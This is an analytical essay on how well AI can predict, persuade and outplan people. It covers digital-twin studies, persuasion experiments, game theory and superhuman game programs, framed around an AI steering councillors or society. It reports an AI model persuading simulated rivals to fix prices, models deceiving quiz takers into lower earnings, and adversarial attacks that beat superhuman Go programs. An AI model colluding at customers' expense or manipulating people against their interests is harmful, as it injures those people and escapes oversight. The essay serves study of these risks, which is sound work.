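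Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins with an even simpler rule, which predicts that each person will give the average answer of the other participants. In all four data sets, the rule was more accurate than the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The rule had an advantage because it used real answers to the new question, which the model usually did not have. But the rule uses no information about the person being predicted, so when a model is less accurate than the rule, its accuracy is weak evidence that it captures anything specific to individuals.

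People's inconsistency explains only part of this failure. Ahn and colleagues used the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to break down the differences between each person's answer and the average answer.

- About 39 per cent was noise that changed between the two occasions.
- About 6 per cent came from a stable tendency to answer high or low on everything.
- About 55 per cent was stable but specific to the question. For example, a councillor might be unusually hostile to new roads but have ordinary views on everything else.

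The twins accounted for about a tenth of this last part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question accounted for 58 per cent. Most of what the twins missed therefore reflected lasting facts about the person, which a better forecaster could in principle predict.

An AI would have to find those facts somewhere, and a general description of someone may not contain them. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins did far better on questions about which policies a person supported than on the other questions, perhaps because party and ideology reveal a lot about policy views. They also found that a simple statistical model, trained on other participants' answers to the same question, extracted two to three times as much from the personal records as the language model did, so the records held useful information that the language model was not using.

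### Models that do better

Predictions are better when the data are closer to the question. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German survey with more than 900 answers per person in a single year. On 183 held-back questions, the best accuracy was 78.8 per cent and the best correlation was 0.59, three times that of Peng and colleagues. These questions came from the same survey as the answers in the prompt, so they probably covered many of the same subjects, whereas Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new ones.

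Correcting twins' answers afterwards can also improve predictions. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, tested this on the film ratings of 500 people. They worked out how the twins' ratings of one film depended on their ratings of others, then applied the same relationship to the real people's ratings. For example, if twins who like two slow films usually like a third, the method predicts that a person who liked the first two will like the third, even if her own twin rates it low. The correction raised the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.52, while adding the same ratings to the prompt raised it to only 0.41.

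An AI would rarely have 500 survey answers from a stranger, but it might have years of their social media posts. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave people's Facebook posts to GPT-4 and three open language models, and asked each model to answer a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them would. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and the models often gave middling answers for people with extreme personalities. Newer models may infer more from the same posts.

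In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 that they trained further on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than the original Llama did, and it also did well on new kinds of task.

Centaur predicts each choice using the choices the same person has just made in the same experiment. Its predictions can reflect, for instance, that someone keeps returning to a slot machine that paid out earlier. This is closer to responding well as events unfold than to simulating a person in advance. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when based on Centaur than when based on GPT. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, a 2026 follow-up by Binz and colleagues found that telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular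 person did not improve its predictions of that person's choices.

### Why groups are easier to predict

Individual surprises largely cancel out in a group. Suppose each of 400 voters independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. A forecaster who predicts yes for any one voter has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. But the number of yes votes will be within about 20 of 240 about 95 per cent of the time, so the forecaster can usually predict the yes share to within five percentage points.

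Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling predictions between people doesn't change their average. A model can therefore predict the average perfectly without giving any information about who will do what. In their own tests, digital twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

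Averaging does not remove an error that all the digital twins share. If 4 per cent of twins refuse a vaccine that 45 per cent of people refuse, the estimate from a million twins will be as wrong as the estimate from a thousand. Across the outcomes that Peng and colleagues studied, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. They calculated that a company could estimate the human average about as accurately by asking ten people.

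### Ten predictions in a row

A plan to steer someone through a conversation may depend on predicting several of her responses. If a twin predicts each response correctly with a probability of 71.7 per cent, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it predicts ten in a row is

0.717^10 ≈ 0.036

or 3.6 per cent. Even at 81.7 per cent, the rate at which people reproduced their own answers, the chance is only 13 per cent.

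This calculation treats accuracy as the chance of an exact match, which overstates the twins' performance because part of their score comes from near misses. It also assumes that responses are independent, which understates their performance. If the twins got some people entirely right and others entirely wrong, they would correctly predict all ten responses for 71.7 per cent of people. Real twins presumably fall between these extremes.

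A planner that gets feedback can change course after each wrong prediction, so even quite weak predictions, right about seven times in ten, can be enough.

Weak predictions are also useful for choosing whom to approach. Suppose a company ranks 1,000 people by how receptive their twins are to an offer and contacts the top 100. If receptiveness follows a bell curve and the correlation between twins and people is 0.2, those 100 will be about 0.35 standard deviations more receptive than average. With a correlation of 0.59, the advantage is about one standard deviation. A fraudster with a million email addresses benefits from even the weaker correlation. An AI that has to win over one specific councillor gains much less, because it cannot replace her with someone easier to persuade.

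### Persuasion

An AI could try to manipulate someone by testing thousands of messages on a simulation of that person and sending the one that worked best. AI Impacts argues that this method fails if people cannot be simulated accurately, and suspects that the upper limit on persuasion is fairly low. But an AI could also persuade people with arguments that work on almost anyone, which requires little knowledge of the individual.

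The largest experiment so far supports this second possibility. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, then rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with the position the model had argued for. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. Personal information about the listener added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

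A smaller study found a larger role for personal information. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people hold short online debates with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the person, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts and the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts, its lead over people was smaller and could have been due to chance. The two studies measured persuasion differently, but Hackenburg's had about 85 times as many participants, so its estimate of the effect of personal information is much more precise.

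These experiments measured opinions, which people can change without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at a harder task, persuading others to act against their own interests.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2025. About 1,200 people took an online quiz for money, and some of them chatted with a persuader who tried to steer them to a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. People chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time with Claude and 59.9 per cent with a human. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, Claude lowered people's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the humans lowered it by about 8, so the people Claude misled earned less.

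An advantage of that size could matter in a vote. Suppose a factory needs the support of at least 6 of 11 councillors, and each is persuaded independently at the same success rates. The human persuader would win a majority about 75 per cent of the time, and the AI about 89 per cent. Real councillors would be much harder to persuade than quiz takers with no stake in the answer, and they would talk to one another.

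The quiz is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction if "against their own interests" includes people who have been deceived about their interests, as fraud victims usually are. It does not refute the prediction, because the stakes were small and the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training. The quiz also did not test whether an AI could get people to do something they know will harm them.

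Comparisons with trained people have been closer. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others with about 5,000 Americans, political messages written by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those written by experts, and more persuasive on some issues. In late 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system that researched its targets online and wrote to them without human help got 54 per cent to click on a link, the same share as human experts. Generic junk mail got 12 per cent. This is one of the few comparisons that measure whether people can be led to act against their own interest. But with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points.

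The email result fits the prediction, but the quiz result is evidence against it. Both studies used models from 2024, and neither required participants to give up much. A stronger test would set current models against professional negotiators or sales staff, with enough money at stake to give participants good reason to refuse.

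## Planning against opponents who respond

An opponent in a contest, unlike someone answering a survey, can gain by doing what a model did not predict. Contests therefore test the third form of the disputed claim, that an AI could respond better than people as events unfold.

### Matching pennies

The simplest such contest is matching pennies. Two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then show it. The guesser wins a penny if the coins match, and the hider wins a penny if they differ. If the hider shows heads with probability p and the guesser always chooses heads, her average gain per round is

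p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A guesser who always calls heads gains an average of 0.2 pennies a round against a hider who shows heads 60 per cent of the time. If the hider shows heads exactly half the time, at random, she gains nothing on average, and no other way of guessing does better. Even a superintelligence that knew everything about his character would gain nothing on average, as long as it could not predict his random device.

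A hider who shows heads half the time is still predictable if the order has a pattern. People who try to be random tend to switch too often. A hider who switches after 60 per cent of rounds may show equal numbers of heads and tails, but a guesser who always expects a switch will win 60 per cent of the time. Even professional tennis players switch their serves too often, although footballers taking penalties come close to the ideal mixture.

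The even random mixture is the hider's minimax strategy, the one that minimizes the most an opponent can win from him. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that both players have such a strategy in any two-player game with finitely many options in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent would win against it than against the minimax strategy. Showing heads 60 per cent of the time has an exploitability of 0.2 pennies a round.

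Exploiting an opponent's habits carries a risk. If the guesser always chooses heads and the hider notices, he can switch to tails and win every round. She could instead choose heads 70 per cent of the time. She would then gain an average of only 0.08 pennies a round from a hider who chooses heads 60 per cent of the time, but her average loss could not exceed 0.4 pennies a round if he changed his play.

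A minimax strategy also does not make an unfair game fair, and a player in a stronger position can win without predicting anything. Suppose the guesser wins seven pennies when both coins show heads. The hider does best by showing heads one time in five, but the guesser still gains 0.6 pennies a round on average, whichever side she chooses.

### Simulating someone who simulates back

If the hider chooses by thinking instead of tossing a coin, the guesser could try to simulate his thoughts. But if he is also simulating hers, a complete simulation of him would contain a simulation of her, which would contain another of him, and so on. If simulating a player always takes more computation than that player uses, at most one of them can fully simulate the other.

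Level-k reasoning ends this regress by assuming that each person stops after a certain number of steps. *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* applies it to people who must guess each other's choices.

- A level-0 hider shows heads out of habit.
- A level-1 guesser expects this and chooses heads.
- A level-2 hider expects that and shows tails.
- A level-3 guesser chooses tails.
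- A level-4 hider goes back to heads.

A level-3 guesser beats a level-2 hider, but a level-5 guesser loses to the same hider because he expects a level-4 hider and chooses heads. Thinking further ahead than an opponent helps only if one knows how far ahead the opponent thinks.

A planner may be unable to predict an opponent by watching what he does. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) concludes that in some games even perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict one another from their past actions alone. When one player acts on a prediction, the other sees the action and may change his behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong.

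### The forecast that defeats itself

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) formalizes the problem of the road builders who defy every map. Suppose that at noon a computer has to print a forecast of whether a woman will vote yes (1) or no (0) that evening. She reads it and always votes the opposite way.

1. The forecast P is correct only if it equals her action A, so P = A.
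2. Her rule is A = not-P.
3. The computer therefore needs a forecast for which P = not-P, and there is none.

More data or a faster computer doesn't help. The argument also doesn't depend on free will, because a simple circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 would defeat any predictor in the same way. Computer scientists call this kind of reasoning a diagonal argument.

A forecast of how a woman will vote can be correct, even if she would vote against any forecast she saw, as long as she never learns of it. The computer might correctly predict that it will print 0, for no, and that she will then vote yes, but printing the correct answer would make it false. A planner who acts on a secret forecast may still reveal it, as a guesser does by winning too often.

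Forecasts of probabilities or percentages can also remain accurate after they are published if people's response changes gradually with the forecast. Suppose a candidate would get 56 per cent of the vote without a published forecast, but some supporters stay at home if a forecast shows him winning, which reduces his share by half a point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 54 per cent then comes true, because 56 − 0.5 × 4 = 54. Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists whenever the result varies continuously with the forecast.

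A predictor much faster than its opponent can wait until the opponent has no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers object that this hardly counts as prediction, but a planner may not need anything more. In 2012 researchers at the University of Tokyo built a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors. It tracks the human hand with a high-speed camera and forms the winning shape a few hundredths of a second later, too quickly for most people to notice. Choosing at random doesn't help against such a machine, because it responds to the choice instead of predicting it.

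### How game programs handle opponents

Chess and Go programs avoid the regress by assuming that any opponent will find the best reply. They have beaten the best players this way for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, by 4 to 1 in 2016. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the highest human chess rating ever reached at 2882, about 770 points below Stockfish's. By the usual formula, a player that far behind would score less than two points in 100 games. The comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

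In poker the cards are hidden, so a good player has to bluff unpredictably. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100. Her opponent must pay $100 for the chance to win $200. If one in three of her bets is a bluff, calling gains him nothing on average (⅓ × 200 − ⅔ × 100 = 0), and neither does folding, even if he knows exactly how often she bluffs. Poker programs approximate such strategies for the whole game. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It won about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands on average, a very large margin.

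These poker methods track every hand a player could hold, which in Texas hold'em means 1,326 hands. Stratego, a war game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10^33 possible arrangements. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of strong human players at Stratego in 2022. It won 42 of 50 games against people, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

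In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program, for a few thousand dollars. It chooses a move in three steps.

1. A neural network that has studied the program's games against itself generates likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. The program plays out several possible moves against each arrangement and estimates the results.
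3. It raises the probability of the moves that did well and picks one at random according to the new probabilities.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss over three weeks. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

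Programs can also beat people when both sides act quickly and at the same time. In Generals.io, players command growing armies on a map they can only partly see, and each turn lasts half a second. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, using only games against itself. It beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The program infers its opponent's hidden moves partly from a public scoreboard of each side's land and troops. Some of its advantage may come from never being slow or tired.

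Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, depended much more on predicting people. It played Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate privately and then move at the same time. Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversations, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to support its plan. In 40 online games it averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, about twice as much as its human opponents. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero owed its success more to good tactics than to persuasion.

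Apart from Cicero, these programs won without a model of the particular person they faced. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts in general, and Ataraxos predicted Niemeijer's hidden pieces as if he played like Ataraxos. These results are good evidence that an AI can respond better than the best people in a closed contest, but they are not evidence that it would do so by simulating its opponents.

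### Winning from a worse position

Chess also shows how large a disadvantage better planning can overcome, because the stronger player can start without some of its pieces. An engine that assumes perfect replies is poorly suited to such games. When it starts a rook down, every move seems to lose, so it has little reason to prefer one that would confuse a human. Leela Chess Zero's developers therefore made versions that expect a weaker opponent.

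Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) shows how much special training helped. In March 2024, grandmaster David Navara beat an ordinary network that started without a knight and had been adjusted to expect a weaker opponent. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, lost clearly to a network trained for such games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman lost more heavily.

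The table combines these matches with results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and from a forum discussion, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

| Missing piece | Human opponents | Time per player | Leela's wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Online players rated over 3000 at one-minute chess | 1 minute | 338 | 50 | 58 |
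| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, from club players to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Knight | David Navara | Fast games | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Fast games | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
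| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 1 | 5 | 2 |

Fabiano Caruana, then second in the world rankings, lost 8½ to ½ in fast games against a version of the chess engine Leela that starts without one of its knights. In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player who could win a series of fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won by 20 to 14.

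Leela did much worse when the players had more time to think. Its results without a rook correspond to a rating of 2909 in fast games but only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem, even though its opponents there were much weaker. The organisers estimate that in a slow game, Leela would be evenly matched with an international master rated about 2400 if it started without a rook, or with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 if it started without a knight. The best players should therefore beat it in slow games if it starts without a rook.

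Beating Leela with an extra rook was still hard. In Jerusalem, nobody did so with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela kept the position complicated, which gave players many chances to make a mistake, so it did not have to predict which mistake they would make.

These matches suggest that people who start with more resources can still lose to a better planner, especially if they have to act quickly. But nobody knows how large an advantage in chess pieces would correspond to controlling courts, factories and power stations. The matches also banned computer help. With an ordinary chess engine on a phone, a beginner who started a rook ahead would almost certainly have beaten Leela.

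### Beating superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than people on average and still be highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games. Yet the attacker plays Go badly, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that human amateurs beat it easily.

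The attacker's main method is to let KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The attacker also won about 6 per cent of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. Human experts have learned this method and can consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

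KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the improved program never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, which took 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, the attacker won up to 92 per cent of its games.

Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds of attack and defence, in which a new attacker trained against the latest KataGo and KataGo trained against the new attacker. They also built a program that used a transformer, a different kind of neural network, but it had the same weakness. One of the results below comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same research. Searching more positions per move makes a program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions.

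| Defended program | Type of attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks it into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New variant of the ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

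More search reduced the losses without preventing them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that defending against any single fixed attack was quick and easy, but the defences did not carry over to new variants, even ones that look almost the same to a person. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI agents that attacked and defended a simulated robot also kept finding ways round each other's latest changes.

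People might therefore defeat a much more capable AI by finding a blind spot, but the attackers had advantages that people may lack. They could practise indefinitely against an unchanging copy of KataGo and query its network while choosing their moves. One attacker needed about 500 processor-days of training to win 60 per cent of its games. Niemeijer, by contrast, had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos and won only one.

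The same method could work against people if they have similar blind spots, but an AI would find it harder to practise. It cannot try a million arguments on a councillor while she stays unchanged between attempts. It could practise on a digital twin of her, but it might then learn to exploit the twin's mistakes instead of hers.

### From games to society

Almost all the programs that won these contests could practice in fast, accurate simulators. Straka and colleagues' simulator plays more than 40 million turns a second, so one second of computing covers about eight months of ordinary play. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which developers can build such simulators. Barak and Edelman point out that someone who has made a proposal to a town council cannot take it back and see how the council would have reacted to a different one, the way a game program can return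 to an earlier position and try another move.

Board games also have fixed rules, and the two sides usually start with equal or nearly equal forces. In Stratego, players can't see where each of the opponent's pieces is, but they know which 40 pieces the opponent starts with. In politics or business, an opponent may have money, allies or information that the AI has never considered. Opponents can also change the rules, for example by postponing a vote, passing a law or switching the AI off.

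More participants also make the outcome less certain. The minimax guarantee does not hold with three or more players, because the others can join forces against one of them. Cicero played much better than its opponents but won only about a quarter of the points. Ataraxos, facing only Niemeijer, scored 85 per cent, counting draws as half a win. Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, did beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but poker players are not allowed to make alliances.

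Tests of AI in business have been small. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its office for about a month. Employees talked Claude into giving them discounts and free goods, and the shop lost money. Andon Labs, which helped run the experiment, later had several AI models compete in a simulated vending-machine business. In early 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its rivals to fix prices. Business competitors, unlike chess players, can all gain by cooperating at their customers' expense, so an AI needs more than skill at winning two-player games.

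Some differences favour the AI. Most people are not as good at their jobs as grandmasters are at chess, and they often have little time to respond. An AI can also take part in many contests at once. One of Leela's computers played up to 22 people at a time, and a company's AI could negotiate with hundreds of councils and learn from each. That would give it some of the practice it could not get from a single negotiation, provided that the councils did not share what they had learned with each other.

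Opponents may have AI systems too, which could remove much of the advantage of having one. *Collective motion of predictive swarms* illustrates this with a simple simulation in which agents compete for a resource and some predict the future before they move. When only a few agents predicted, they gathered more than the others, but when most of their rivals also predicted, the agents that predicted more gathered less.

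Access to AI can also make people better players. Stafford describes a study of 125 years of chess tournaments, in which players born after about 1980, who could learn from strong engines while young, improved faster than earlier generations. These younger players are still far weaker than the engines, so people seem likely to gain more from using an AI during a contest than from learning from one beforehand, if they can trust it to work for them.
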